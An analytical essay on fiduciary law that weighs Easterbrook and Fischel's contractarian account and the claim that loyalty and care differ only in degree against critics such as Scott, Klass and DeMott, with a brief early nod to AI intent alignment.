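# Do loyalty and care differ only in degree? The contractarian view of fiduciary duty, its critics, and the split between an AI's intent and its capability

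## Loyalty, care and the problem of acting for someone else

A fiduciary is someone who manages the affairs of another person, called the principal. Trustees, company directors and agents are all fiduciaries. They owe the principal a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal and not for themselves, and a duty of care, which means doing the job with reasonable diligence and skill. Scholars disagree about whether disloyalty is a different kind of wrong from carelessness or differs from it only in degree.

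The dispute is about three claims. The contract thesis is that fiduciary duties are terms the parties would have agreed to if bargaining had been free. The degree thesis is that breaches of loyalty and of care are the same kind of wrong and differ only in degree. The kind thesis is that loyalty is a different sort of duty from care, not a stricter version of it.

The degree thesis and the kind thesis contradict each other. The contract thesis concerns where the duties come from, so someone could accept it and still think that the parties would have agreed to two quite different terms. In practice, though, the positions tend to go together. The American law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the contract thesis its best-known statement in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), and they are also the chief defenders of the degree thesis. Their opponents regard the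 main fiduciary duties as rules that the law imposes from outside the bargain, many of which the parties cannot waive. Laby (2008), in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, speaks of "two warring camps".

People who study AI took up the distinction because a system that works for someone can fail in two similar ways. It can pursue something the person does not want, or it can lack the ability to deliver what the person does want. Many of them study a system's aims, under the name intent alignment, separately from its abilities. The legal dispute bears on whether that separation is sound.

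### Trustees, directors and agents

A fiduciary holds power or discretion over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. For example, a parent who wants to provide for a young child might transfer money to a trustee. The trustee becomes the money's legal owner, decides how to invest it and pays it out according to the parent's instructions. The money is for the child, whom lawyers call the beneficiary, but the child has no say in how it is invested.

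Company directors hold a similar power over a business. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, the board manages the corporation's affairs or directs those who do, so the shareholders who invested in the company do not run it. An agent in the ordinary sense is someone a principal engages to act for them, for instance to negotiate a sale or sign a contract.

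Trustees, directors and agents owe fiduciary duties automatically, and courts impose the duties on others case by case. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, gives the example of *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), which concerned an investment adviser. The court noted that investment advisers are not fiduciaries as a class, but it held this one to fiduciary duties because he had presented himself as expert and trustworthy and his client could not check his work. A stockbroker who merely carries out a customer's orders is usually not a fiduciary. Laby reports that courts in some American states treat a broker as one only if he controls the account in practice.

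### What each duty requires

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act for the principal and not for himself or a third party. It rules out taking the principal's property. It also covers conflicts of interest, where the fiduciary stands to gain personally from a decision he makes on the principal's behalf. A fiduciary with a conflict can sometimes go ahead, but only if he first discloses the relevant facts and the principal consents.

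The duty of care requires a fiduciary to act with reasonable diligence and skill. The standard is objective, so a court compares the fiduciary with a prudent person in similar circumstances or, if the principal hired the fiduciary for special expertise, with a prudent person who has that expertise. A trustee who means well and tries hard can therefore still fail to meet the standard.

Everyone in the debate agrees on how to classify some breaches. A director who moves company money into her own bank account breaches the duty of loyalty. A director who votes to buy another business without reading the papers breaches the duty of care, even if she gains nothing from the purchase and hopes it will go well. Scott (1986), in *The Role of Preconceptions in Policy Analysis in Law*, a reply to an article Fischel co-wrote, describes the two extremes as theft and poor business judgment.

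In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), a Supreme Court of New Jersey case, members of one family committed both breaches. The family firm, Pritchard & Baird, was a reinsurance broker, a go-between for insurers that insure one another, and it held millions of dollars of its clients' money in trust. Two sons, both directors, took more than $10 million of that money for themselves, according to Kesten and Kraakman (2025) in *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank*. They called the withdrawals loans, and the firm became insolvent. Their mother, the only other director, never went to the office, never read a financial statement and knew nothing of the firm's business, according to Quimbee's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, a summary for law students. The sons were disloyal, while their mother was careless. The court held her estate liable in negligence for her failure to stop her sons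 from stealing, a ruling that Kesten and Kraakman consider bad law.

Disloyalty often looks less like theft than this. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Loyalty*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a hypothetical oil company whose controlling shareholder, Mikhail, owns half the shares. (In Delaware, controlling shareholders owe fiduciary duties too.) He also owns all of a second company. The market price of oil is $16 a barrel, but he has the oil company sell to his second company for $10. The other shareholders' half of the proceeds is therefore $5 a barrel instead of $8. Mikhail gets $5 through the oil company and another $6 when his second company resells the barrel, for a total of $11. Someone who saw the price but didn't know who owned the buyer might blame a careless sales department.

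### Agency costs and incomplete contracts

Economists describe all of these relationships with a single model. Sitkoff says an agency problem arises whenever one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to take discretionary actions that affect the principal's welfare and that the principal can observe only imperfectly. The term "agent" is broader here than in law and includes trustees and directors. The agent's interests never match the principal's exactly, and where they differ the agent may favour his own. Agency costs are the principal's losses from this divergence, plus the cost of monitoring the agent and of other safeguards.

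Sitkoff illustrates the point with a house-sale example from Easterbrook and Fischel. Suppose a real estate agent works on a 5 per cent commission and could raise the sale price by $1,000 with another $100 worth of effort. Her share of the increase would be $50, so the effort would leave her $50 worse off. She does not make it, and the owner forgoes $950. An owner selling the house herself would have made the effort.

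The owner can protect herself in several ways, but each works only partly. She can pay by results, but the commission already does that, and no payment scheme short of selling the house to the agent fully aligns the agent's interests with hers. Judging the agent by the outcome is unreliable, because a house may fail to sell when the agent is idle, the asking price is too high or the market slumps, and the owner can seldom tell which happened. She could watch the agent at work, but people often hire an agent because they lack the expertise to do the job themselves, which also makes it hard to judge how well someone else is doing it.

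The remaining option is detailed instructions, but almost any such agreement will be an incomplete contract, meaning that it does not say what the parties must do in every circumstance. No one can foresee every circumstance, and writing instructions for all the foreseeable ones would cost too much. A principal who managed it might also regret it, since the point of hiring an expert is usually to let the expert respond to events.

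In the economic account, fiduciary duties make up for what the contract leaves out. They are broad standards that let a court decide, after the fiduciary has acted, whether he used his discretion in the principal's interest. The court fills the gap with what the parties would have agreed to if they had foreseen the situation, and the prospect of having to pay for a breach deters the fiduciary from committing one. Sitkoff regards this deterrence as the core function of fiduciary law, once one strips away its "moralizing rhetoric".

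Agency costs are defined broadly. A real estate agent imposes one on the owner by leaving $100 of effort undone, and also by taking a secret payment from the buyer. Anyone who thinks fiduciary law exists to reduce agency costs therefore has some reason to see the two as versions of one wrong, which explains much of the appeal of the degree thesis.

### How American corporate law treats the two breaches

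Courts, however, do not treat careless directors and conflicted directors alike. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not review the merits of a business decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. Courts instead look at whether the directors informed themselves and acted rationally, according to *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, by the Delaware law firm Ross Aronstam & Moritz. A decision can turn out very badly and still be safe from review. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* mentions a New York case in which the court absolved the directors of American Express after they gave up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money and got nothing convincing in return.

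The rule applies only if the directors inform themselves first. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had not done so. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had negotiated a sale of the company at $55 a share. He had proposed that price himself after working out what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, and he did not tell the board how he had reached it. He called a special meeting at a day's notice and spoke for twenty minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. The meeting lasted two hours, as *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* recounts, and the directors approved the sale. The court held them personally liable for gross negligence.

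Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the one case in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for a breach of the duty of care, and says a court would probably not do the same today. The price of directors' liability insurance rose sharply after the decision. The Delaware legislature then allowed companies to adopt charter clauses that remove damages for breaches of care, but not for breaches of loyalty, and such clauses are now standard.

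Delaware courts were traditionally stricter with directors who had a conflict of interest. They reviewed these directors' transactions for "entire fairness", asking whether both the dealing and the price were fair. The law firm Stradley Ronon, in *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections*, places this standard at the opposite end of the spectrum from the business judgment rule. The remedies can be harsher too. Frankel notes in *Fiduciary duties* that fiduciaries must hand over ill-gotten profits even if the principal lost nothing, a remedy known as disgorgement.

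Delaware narrowed its courts' review of conflicted transactions in 2025, when a statute created safe harbours for them. The state's Supreme Court upheld the statute on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). Open Casebook explains that if a director has an interest in a transaction and a majority of fully informed, disinterested directors approves it, a court can no longer award damages because of the conflict. So courts do not always review conflicted decisions now. But unlike a disinterested director who has informed herself, a conflicted director still needs a safe harbour, typically the approval of people who have no conflict, or else has to face a court's inquiry into fairness.

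Both sides accept this difference in treatment but disagree about what explains it, and some explanations do not require a difference in kind. Scott, for example, thinks the distinction between the duties is central to corporate law, but his reasons are largely practical. In a loyalty case, a court can often compare the price in one or two transactions with a market price. In a care case, it has to work out how far a manager's effort and attention, rather than other factors, contributed to a business disaster. Scott would rather leave that judgment to the markets in which managers compete for jobs and companies compete for capital. His reasons would hold even if carelessness and disloyalty were fundamentally the same wrong. Someone who thinks the duties differ in kind would say instead that courts treat the disloyal director differently because she has broken a different sort of duty.

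The charter clauses that followed *Van Gorkom* fit either explanation. A contractarian can point out that companies widely adopted them once the law allowed it, which suggests that shareholders and directors did not much want courts to enforce the duty of care with damages. Someone who thinks loyalty and care differ in kind can respond that the legislature never offered companies the same choice about loyalty.

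## Fiduciary duties as terms the parties would have agreed to

Easterbrook and Fischel argue that the duties of trustees, directors and other fiduciaries are ordinary contract terms that the parties left for courts to write. In their 1993 article, which also appeared in Spanish as *Contrato y obligación fiduciaria*, they defend this contract thesis in four steps:

1. Some tasks, such as investing money or fighting a lawsuit, are expensive to specify and to monitor.
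2. For tasks like these, the agent does not promise particular acts. He promises loyalty to the principal's goal and care in pursuing it.
3. Courts then fill the gaps with what the parties would have chosen if bargaining had cost them nothing.
4. Fiduciary duties are therefore the same sort of obligation as other contract terms, and they have "no moral footing".

Klass (2016), in *What If Fiduciary Obligations Are Like Contractual Ones?*, quotes that last phrase and calls the position radical. On this view, "fiduciary" is a label for contracts in which the work is very costly to specify and monitor.

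Easterbrook and Fischel write that the only promise that makes sense between managers and shareholders is "to work hard and honestly", a line quoted by the law blog Truth on the Market in *Scrapping the Notion of Fiduciary Duties Owed to Shareholders* (2007). Putting effort and honesty in a single promise fits the thesis that loyalty and care differ only in degree, but that thesis needs further argument.

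### Coase, Jensen and Meckling, and the market for capital

The idea of asking what the parties would have chosen comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Easterbrook and Fischel read his article "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) as showing that when bargaining is expensive, the law can help both parties by prescribing the result they would have reached if bargaining were cheap. Principal and agent both enter the relationship to gain from it. The best terms are those that maximize their total gain, which they can divide through the agent's fee.

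A court therefore cannot make principals richer by demanding more selflessness from agents. As long as agents are free to set their fees, a stricter duty means higher fees or fewer agents.

The account of agency costs comes from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 described the firm as a nexus of contracts among the people who deal with it. According to Hill and Kourabas (2026), in *Competing Visions of the Corporation and Fiduciary Obligation*, this view came to dominate American corporate law scholarship. Jensen and Meckling also said that a corporation can no more have moral responsibilities than a lump of coal can. Easterbrook and Fischel's claim that the duties of directors and trustees have no moral basis needs separate support, because directors and trustees, unlike corporations, are people.

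Easterbrook (1984), in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare*, gave a reason to think that managers would promise to serve investors. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had portrayed the managers of large companies in 1932 as out of control, because each company had thousands of shareholders and none of them had much reason to keep watch. Easterbrook replied that investors know this when they buy, and that they pay little for the shares if managers promise them little. Founders who want to raise money therefore profit from offering binding protections that are worth more to investors than they cost to provide.

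Some of the protections are checks on managers before they act, such as outside directors on the board. Where these would cost too much, managers can instead agree to be penalized afterwards if they misbehave. Easterbrook puts fiduciary duties in this second group and calls them a form of "subsequent settling-up".

As evidence, Easterbrook points out that companies give investors protections that no law requires. They sell voting shares to outsiders, who can use the votes to remove the managers. They appoint disinterested directors, who frequently oust the executives who invited them onto the board. He admits that the theory is hard to test, since nobody can compare the price of Apple's shares with the price they would fetch under ideal governance, and he calls his evidence suggestive, not conclusive. It is also better evidence about votes and boards than about loyalty, because state law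 already imposed a duty of loyalty, so we can infer less from that duty about what managers would have volunteered.

### What a stricter duty costs a stockbroker's client

Easterbrook and Fischel illustrate the price effect with a stockbroker who recommends shares to a client. Suppose a court decides that the broker's duty of loyalty allows him to recommend only shares whose value he has personally investigated, and bars his firm from trading on its own account while it is making recommendations to clients. Suppose the court also knows that the parties would have preferred laxer terms, but holds that commercial honour matters more than economic advantage.

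The client who brought the case may enjoy a windfall, but firms would then adjust, and clients would pay more or get less. A firm like Merrill Lynch could separate its advice business from its trading business, but it would lose any savings from combining them. Its brokers could do the extra research and charge for it, even though the price of a share in a competitive market already reflects more information than one broker could gather. They could stop making recommendations, but clients would then lose useful advice about how to balance their investments. Or the firm could ask each client to waive the rule, which would mean long telephone calls and a delay while forms went back and forth.

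The example shows that clients pay for strict duties, but not that the duties aren't worth the price. A nervous investor might gladly pay a higher commission for a broker whose firm has nothing to sell. Easterbrook and Fischel answer that if clients valued the protection at more than its cost, the parties would have agreed to it in a costless bargain, and the court should impose it. The disagreement therefore depends on facts about what clients value and what else protects them. Much of the argument's force comes from the example's assumption that the market price already protects clients quite well.

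The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, faced a similar problem in 1988, when it considered whether the brokerage E. F. Hutton could trade ahead of its customers. Suppose a dealer will buy a share for $10 and sell it for $10.25, earning the 25-cent gap for standing ready to trade. A customer tells the dealer to sell her share for $10.25, and a buyer offers that price. The dealer trades ahead if it sells the buyer one of its own shares and leaves the customer waiting.

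A simple reading of the duty of loyalty would forbid this, because the customer comes first. But Easterbrook and Fischel point out that a dealer who had to fill the customer's order first would earn nothing from the gap and would need to charge her a fee instead. If the fee were 25 cents, she would end up with $10, the same as if she had sold to the dealer.

The commissioners split three to two. Relying on the parties' reasonable expectations, the majority presumed that a customer expects to come first, but allowed an actual agreement to override the presumption if the customer knew of the dealer's practice. The two dissenters would have presumed the opposite. Easterbrook and Fischel treat the case as a model of how to apply a fiduciary duty, because the Commission was trying to work out what the parties wanted. They also suggest a test of which side was right. If dealers respond by getting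 customers' consent to trading ahead, and not by raising their fees, then the dissenters' rule would have been better because it would have saved the parties the work of arranging consent.

### Why duties vary from one relation to another

The strongest evidence for the contract thesis is that fiduciary duties differ so much. If loyalty were a single moral requirement, one might expect it to demand much the same of everyone who owes it. Easterbrook and Fischel list relations to which courts have applied the word "fiduciary", and the duties they found in 1993 vary widely:

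| Relation | Loyalty | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee and beneficiary | Must act for the beneficiary's exclusive benefit | High degree of prudence |
| Lawyer and client | As strict as a trustee's | Ordinary diligence |
| Director and shareholder | Strong | Weak, because of the business judgment rule |
| Union and worker | Strong; the union may not take payments from employers | Fair representation only |
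| Bank and borrower | None; the bank may lend to the borrower's rival | Must not cut off credit abruptly |
| Franchisor and franchisee | None; the franchisor may open a competing business | Must not exploit the franchisee's dependence on the brand |

They explain many of the differences by how hard it would be for the parties to protect themselves in other ways. Directors owe duties to shareholders but not to lenders or employees, because lenders and employees can easily write the protections they want into their contracts. A lawyer owes strict loyalty because the client can neither supervise the work nor judge the effort from the result. A stockbroker owes less because his client can easily rely on the market price for protection.

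Other differences depend on what the relationship is for. A trustee can protect a beneficiary by spreading the money over many investments, so banning the trustee from deals in which he has an interest does little harm. Business partners and managers are supposed to look for new opportunities, and letting them profit from some of these gives them a reason to look.

Small private businesses have no market price to protect the buyer, so the comparison between lawyers and brokers also predicts stricter duties for people who advise on buying them than for people who advise on listed shares. Easterbrook and Fischel report this pattern.

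Unions fit the theory less well. A worker usually cannot choose a different union to represent her, and she cannot easily check how well it handles her complaint, so the theory predicts a demanding duty of care. But courts give unions a great deal of freedom. Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that members may prefer the union to spend its limited money on a strike fund or the next round of negotiations. They may be right, but the theory would have explained strict treatment of unions at least as easily.

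Contractarians and their critics also agree that fiduciary duties vary with the situation. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, a leading critic of the contract thesis, thinks any analysis of fiduciary obligation should start from this fact. In *Beyond Metaphor* (1988), she argues that courts built up the category by analogy with relations they already regarded as fiduciary, and fitted the duties to the kind of power each fiduciary held. She concludes that the law uses fiduciary obligation to control one person's discretion in a range of situations, for various reasons, and that little more can be said about it in general.

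Easterbrook and Fischel reply that this leaves DeMott with no theory, and that only another theory can beat a theory. They have a point, since no one could have predicted from her account that lawyers owe more than stockbrokers. But the lack of a rival does not make a theory true, and the law may have developed for several reasons that no single theory captures.

### Whether judges reason this way

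Judges in fiduciary cases have often written about honour rather than bargaining costs. Sitkoff quotes the best-known example of this moral rhetoric, Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), which holds a trustee to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". Easterbrook and Fischel accept that judges do not think like Coase, but say their theory is about what judges do, not how judges explain it.

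They then reread *Meinhard* to show that the court's moral language conceals a hypothetical bargain. Salmon had leased a New York hotel for twenty years, and Meinhard had put up half the money in return for a share of the profits. As the lease was ending, the landlord proposed a much larger building at more than ten times the rent. Salmon accepted without telling Meinhard. The New York Court of Appeals ruled four to three that Salmon should have told him.

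According to Easterbrook and Fischel, both sides were asking what the parties' deal covered. Cardozo supposed that the landlord might have made the offer to Meinhard as well had he known about him, and that Meinhard should have had the chance to compete for it. Judge Andrews, in dissent, thought the parties had implicitly agreed to go on together only if the lease was renewed on much the same terms. This is a plausible reading of the two opinions, but if it is right, all seven judges asked the same hypothetical question and still disagreed on the answer.

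*Jordan v. Duff & Phelps* (1987) is a clearer example because the judges used the method openly. Jordan, a securities analyst, owned shares in his employer and had to sell them back when he left. He resigned without knowing that the firm was in talks about a sale that would have made the shares far more valuable. Easterbrook, by then a federal appeals judge, asked in the majority opinion what the parties would have agreed to if they had "dickered about the subject explicitly". He concluded that the firm had to tell Jordan about the talks unless they had agreed otherwise. Richard Posner, another founder of law and economics, dissented, but Easterbrook and Fischel note that he also reasoned from a hypothetical contract.

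The decision prompted DeMott to write *Beyond Metaphor*. Hill and Kourabas report that she called the decision "literally unprecedented in prior Anglo-American caselaw". Easterbrook and Fischel dispute this, noting that Austin Scott, for decades the leading authority on American trust law, took a contractual approach as early as 1949. DeMott had relied on a 1979 decision that imposed fiduciary duties in a franchise, but they add that the same court later treated that decision as being about contract interpretation.

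American courts have since moved towards the contract view, at least in business cases. Hill and Kourabas say Delaware's courts are increasingly committed to freedom of contract, and quote a 2022 decision in which the court called Delaware "a contractarian state". Some judges resist this view. In 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that business entities are never wholly creatures of contract, "[n]or are they a nexus of contracts", though in the same case he enforced shareholders' promise not to sue for breach of fiduciary duty.

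The claim that judges do not reason this way is therefore less true now than in 1993. But Hill and Kourabas trace part of the change to Jensen and Meckling's influence, and the reasoning of judges who have absorbed a theory is poor evidence that the theory explains how earlier judges reasoned.

### What a hypothetical bargain can show

*Meinhard* and *Jordan* suggest that a court can reach more than one answer by asking what the parties would have agreed to. Klass explains that the method concerns what perfectly rational and fully informed people would have agreed to with unlimited time, not what the actual parties would have, since they might have been stubborn, ill-informed or in a hurry. The answer depends on facts that courts rarely have, such as how much risk the parties would accept, how far the law affects their behaviour, and how much a damaged reputation would hurt the agent. Without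 such facts, Klass warns, it is easy to tell "just-so stories" in favour of whichever rule one already prefers.

Easterbrook and Fischel concede that judges know less than the parties and have trouble constructing hypothetical contracts. They suggest that courts look at real ones. When enough money is at stake, people do bargain in detail, and a court can use the terms they chose as a model for people who left the matter open. The charter clauses that became standard after *Van Gorkom* are evidence of the terms people choose.

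This is a good answer where such contracts exist. It is less helpful for guardians and wards, and even in business, the people who bargain over a term may differ from those who don't. For example, a founder who negotiates for the right to run a competing company probably already has one in mind.

A separate objection is that, even if a court knew what terms the parties would have agreed to, their hypothetical agreement would not give either of them a reason to hold the other to those terms, as actual agreement does. Klass quotes the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, who argued in 1989 that once we know a rule makes the parties better off, saying that they would have chosen it is "pure window-dressing". On this view, appealing to what the parties would have chosen is really an argument about their welfare.

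Easterbrook and Fischel could accept this without losing much. They think courts should maximise the parties' joint welfare, and imagining a bargain helps courts work out what would do so. Klass agrees that the method is useful, because people who are bargaining think about the price as well as the duty. Imagining the bargain can remind a judge who wants to help clients by making brokers more loyal that clients will pay for that loyalty. But if the argument rests on welfare, anyone who thinks fiduciary law also serves other purposes can use the method as a check on costs and still reject the conclusion.

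### Whether being like a contract term is enough

Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that fiduciary duties are the same kind of obligation as contractual duties. Klass replies that the two categories classify obligations by different criteria. An obligation is contractual because of how it arose, usually through an agreement in which each side gives something. It is fiduciary because of the relationship between the people and what it requires of them. He compares the categories to organic produce and leafy greens. A vegetable can be both, but you can't infer that it is a leafy green from the fact that it is organic.

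Some fiduciaries plainly do not take on their duties in the way that contracting parties do. Klass notes that courts have held that parents owe fiduciary duties to their children, and children do not hire their parents. Most fiduciaries do choose their role, but he argues that choosing a role differs from choosing its duties. A member of Congress accepts a duty not to take bribes when she takes office, but people do not run for Congress in order to acquire that duty, and the law does not impose it for the sake of her freedom to choose. Someone who contracts to buy a car, by contrast, takes on the duty to pay because doing so gets her the car.

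Klass thinks executors and guardians are often more like the member of Congress, because they take on a position with certain powers and the duties come with it. A financial adviser is closer to the car buyer, because the client may be paying partly for the adviser's loyalty and care. If Klass is right, the stockbroker is about the most favourable example Easterbrook and Fischel could have picked, and conclusions drawn from it may not apply to guardians.

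According to Hill and Kourabas, DeMott objects that contract law generally lets people pursue their own advantage, while fiduciary law does not and often applies regardless of what the parties intended. Contracts do carry a duty of good faith, but it is much weaker than fiduciary duty. Klass quotes the legal scholar Daniel Markovits, who says that good faith leaves the parties as self-interested within the contract as they were without it, provided they stick to its terms.

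Easterbrook and Fischel reply that there is no sharp boundary between good faith and fiduciary duty, and that courts demand more of the agent as the cost of spelling out his obligations rises. They can add that people are free to promise unselfish service, so a contract could still include a duty to put someone else first. This answers the objection about self-interest but not the point about intention, which depends on how far the parties can set the duties aside. Sitkoff, who is sympathetic to the economic approach, says that committed contractarians have had trouble explaining why the law makes some fiduciary rules compulsory. He uses "contractarian" in a weaker sense, to mean that fiduciary relationships are voluntary and that economic contract theory helps explain them, without implying that fiduciary law is part of contract law.

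Fiduciary duties could still have a moral basis even if Easterbrook and Fischel were right about all of this. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise, and Klass mentions the moral obligation to perform as one possible reason for enforcing contracts. If a trustee's duties are promises, they have whatever moral standing promises have. Easterbrook and Fischel's argument supports at most the conclusion that a disloyal trustee does the same sort of wrong as anyone else who breaks a serious promise.

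## The argument that shirking and self-dealing are the same wrong

The best-known argument that loyalty and care differ only in degree comes from Fischel and Bradley's *The Role of Liability Rules and the Derivative Suit in Corporate Law* (1986). Fischel and Easterbrook restated it in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991).

Fischel and Bradley were criticizing a draft by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics that recommends legal rules. The draft concerned derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the corporation's behalf, usually because the managers are unlikely to sue themselves. It exposed managers to more liability for disloyalty than for carelessness, and made it harder for courts to dismiss suits over disloyalty. The drafters reasoned that markets, peer pressure and public disclosure normally keep managers careful enough without much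 litigation.

Fischel and Bradley replied that there is "no difference between working less hard than promised" for the same pay and taking more pay than promised for the same work. The first breaches the duty of care and the second the duty of loyalty, but both are agency costs and both leave shareholders poorer. Scott, who commented on the paper at the conference where they presented it, says their draft called the distinction between the duties "artificial". The published version says only that the distinction is "not at all clear", but still asserts that the two cases are equivalent.

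### A manager who costs the owners $20,000

Suppose a company pays a manager $200,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $100 an hour. In one case, she works 1,800 hours and plays golf for the other 200. In another, she works all 2,000 hours but pays herself an extra $20,000 that the owners never agreed to. If an hour of her work is worth $100 to the owners, they lose $20,000 either way.

The argument that these are the same wrong has three premises:

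1. The owners lose the same amount in both cases.
2. Both cases involve a conflict of interest. The manager would like more leisure or more money, and the owners would like her to have neither at their expense.
3. The law has the same purpose in both cases, which is to deter managers from causing such losses when deterrence costs less than it saves.

If nothing else matters, a court should care only how much the owners lost, how easily they could have protected themselves and how much a lawsuit costs, not whether she played golf or took the money. These are all matters of degree. A huge theft might call for a harsher response than a few lazy afternoons, but only for the same reason that it calls for a harsher response than a small theft. *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?* (Spamann 2015) presents a formal model in which the duties of care and loyalty are continuous, and credits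 Fischel and Bradley with anticipating this.

The losses are equal only because her work in the example is worth exactly what she is paid. Companies usually hire managers hoping that their work will be worth more than their pay. If each hour were worth $150, the golf would cost the owners $30,000 and the theft would still cost them $20,000.

The manager's gains differ too. Suppose she values an hour of golf at $40. If she skips 200 hours of work to play, she gains $8,000 worth of golf and costs the owners $20,000, so together they are $12,000 worse off. If she takes $20,000, she gains exactly what the owners lose. Easterbrook and Fischel judge contract terms by the parties' total gain, and by that standard the golf is worse than the theft. Most people would say the theft is worse. An economist can partly explain this by the effort thieves spend on concealment and the money owners spend on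 locks and auditors. But people may also object to theft for reasons unrelated to total losses.

Without the premise about conflicts of interest, the argument would treat a mistake as the same wrong as theft. A manager who misreads a sales forecast might also cost the owners $20,000, and few people would say that she has done the same thing as a thief. Fischel and Bradley avoid this conclusion by choosing a manager who gives less effort than she promised. But many careless managers don't withhold effort, so the example covers only part of the duty of care.

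Deterrence is also probably not the law's only purpose. *In Praise of Derivative Suits* (Schwartz 1986) objects that liability also compensates injured people. Compensation would not distinguish the two cases, since the owners would need $20,000 in either. Disgorgement would, because the manager can return money he took but not time he spent playing golf.

### Why the contract thesis does not imply the degree thesis

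Contracts often attach different consequences to different kinds of promises. Under the manager's contract, she might lose $100 for every hour she misses, but if she takes money, she might have to repay it and lose her job and her bonus. Someone who thinks fiduciary duties are contract terms has no reason to find this strange.

The degree thesis follows from the contract thesis only if we add that sensible parties would care about nothing except the size of the expected losses and the cost of preventing them. The contract thesis does not include this claim about what people want. An owner might tolerate some idleness but refuse ever to employ a thief, even if the thief would cost her less.

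Legislatures and courts have treated the duties as separate terms. Rhee (2025) says the classic duty of loyalty is "functionally identical in all laws" governing American firms, while the duty of care has diverged. If care were only a weaker form of loyalty, we might expect the two to vary together. The divergence is only weak evidence against the degree thesis, though, because the cost of policing effort may vary more across kinds of firm than the cost of policing self-dealing.

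Some scholars accept much of the economic account but still treat the duties as distinct. Sitkoff thinks the parties can refine their duties by agreement, but lists loyalty and care as two general duties. Rock (2001) argues in *Islands of Conscious Power* that firms exist largely to replace legal rules with norms that no court enforces. He sees the duty of care as mostly one of these norms, which the business judgment rule protects by keeping courts out. The duty of loyalty, by contrast, is a legal rule that stops those in control from paying themselves more than their share. In his view, courts step in mainly when norms fail, typically because someone is making a last deal and no longer needs the others' goodwill.

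The degree thesis also does not depend on the contract thesis. Velasco's *A Defense of the Corporate Law Duty of Care* treats loyalty and care as parts of a single obligation to act in the beneficiary's interests in all relevant respects. Velasco does not say that they differ only in degree, but someone could argue for that view from his single obligation without appealing to a bargain.

### Scott's reply about theft and poor judgment

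Scott thinks Fischel and Bradley rely on a boundary case, loafing, which can be seen as a lack of effort (a breach of care) or as extra pay (a breach of loyalty). He says this doesn't show that the duties are really the same, because most breaches, such as theft and poor business judgment, clearly fall under one duty or the other.

Scott is right that a blurred boundary does not abolish a distinction. But in the published version of their argument, Fischel and Bradley classify loafing as a breach of care and then deny that it differs from taking extra pay, so their argument does not depend on loafing being hard to classify. Scott's point is stronger as an objection to their choice of example. The duty of care also covers neglect and incompetence by people who gain nothing, like the directors in *Van Gorkom*, and we learn little about them from the equivalence between playing golf and taking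 $20,000.

A defender of the degree thesis could try to join the extremes by pointing out that small steps connect loafing to theft. A manager might take long lunches, then take a holiday on the company jet, then pad her expenses and finally forge an invoice, and it is hard to say at which step she becomes disloyal. But this series doesn't include a manager who works hard and makes a bad decision.

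Scott also argues that Fischel and Bradley's reasons for distrusting liability apply mostly to liability for carelessness. Fischel and Bradley say that courts struggle to tell bad decisions from bad luck and see a skewed sample of decisions, because most lawsuits follow bad outcomes. They also say that managers who fear being sued will avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. For example, a project with an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $10 million is worth $10 million on average. Shareholders with many other investments would want the company to go ahead, but a manager who expects a lawsuit if the project fails might turn it down.

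These arguments give little reason to tolerate forged invoices. A court can tell that an invoice is false without second-guessing a business strategy, and a rule against forging invoices does not stop anyone from backing a good project.

Scott therefore agrees with Fischel and Bradley about much of the duty of care. He thinks there is a better, though still tentative, case for abolishing liability for carelessness while keeping it for disloyalty. Velasco objects that even this goes too far, because most arguments against the duty of care support enforcing it less, as American courts already do, rather than abolishing it.

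### Whether markets deter theft as well as idleness

Some of Fischel and Bradley's arguments do apply to disloyalty. Fischel and Bradley point out that managers who perform badly can expect lower pay in future, and they count self-dealing as bad performance. If self-dealing lowers a manager's future pay, perhaps courts don't need to punish it.

Scott answers that executives about to retire have little to fear from the job market. Fischel and Bradley accept that older workers gain more from performing badly, but suggest that companies can reduce the problem by promising a lump sum at retirement for satisfactory work. That would help only if the lump sum were worth more than what the executive could take.

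The economist Demsetz (1986), in *A Commentary on Liability Rules and the Derivative Suit in Corporate Law*, makes Scott's point more broadly. Markets discipline people who want to keep working as managers, but someone who commits a serious fraud may be willing to give up that career for one large payoff. Investors therefore need lawsuits as well as markets to protect them from disloyalty.

Demsetz grants that Fischel and Bradley are right if we judge the two breaches only by their effect on shareholders. He still wants the law to treat them differently, because courts are better at judging embezzlement than complex business decisions and markets are worse at deterring it. So someone can accept everything in the $20,000 example and still want separate rules. But the competence of courts and the strength of markets are also matters of degree, so a defender of the degree thesis could add them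 to the factors that determine how strict the law should be.

Fischel and Bradley think the American Law Institute may have it backwards, and that markets might restrain overpayment better than idleness, because owners can probably monitor a manager's pay more easily than her effort. They also say excess leisure is probably the largest single source of agency costs. If so, it is odd to use lawsuits to restrain overpayment but leave idleness to the market.

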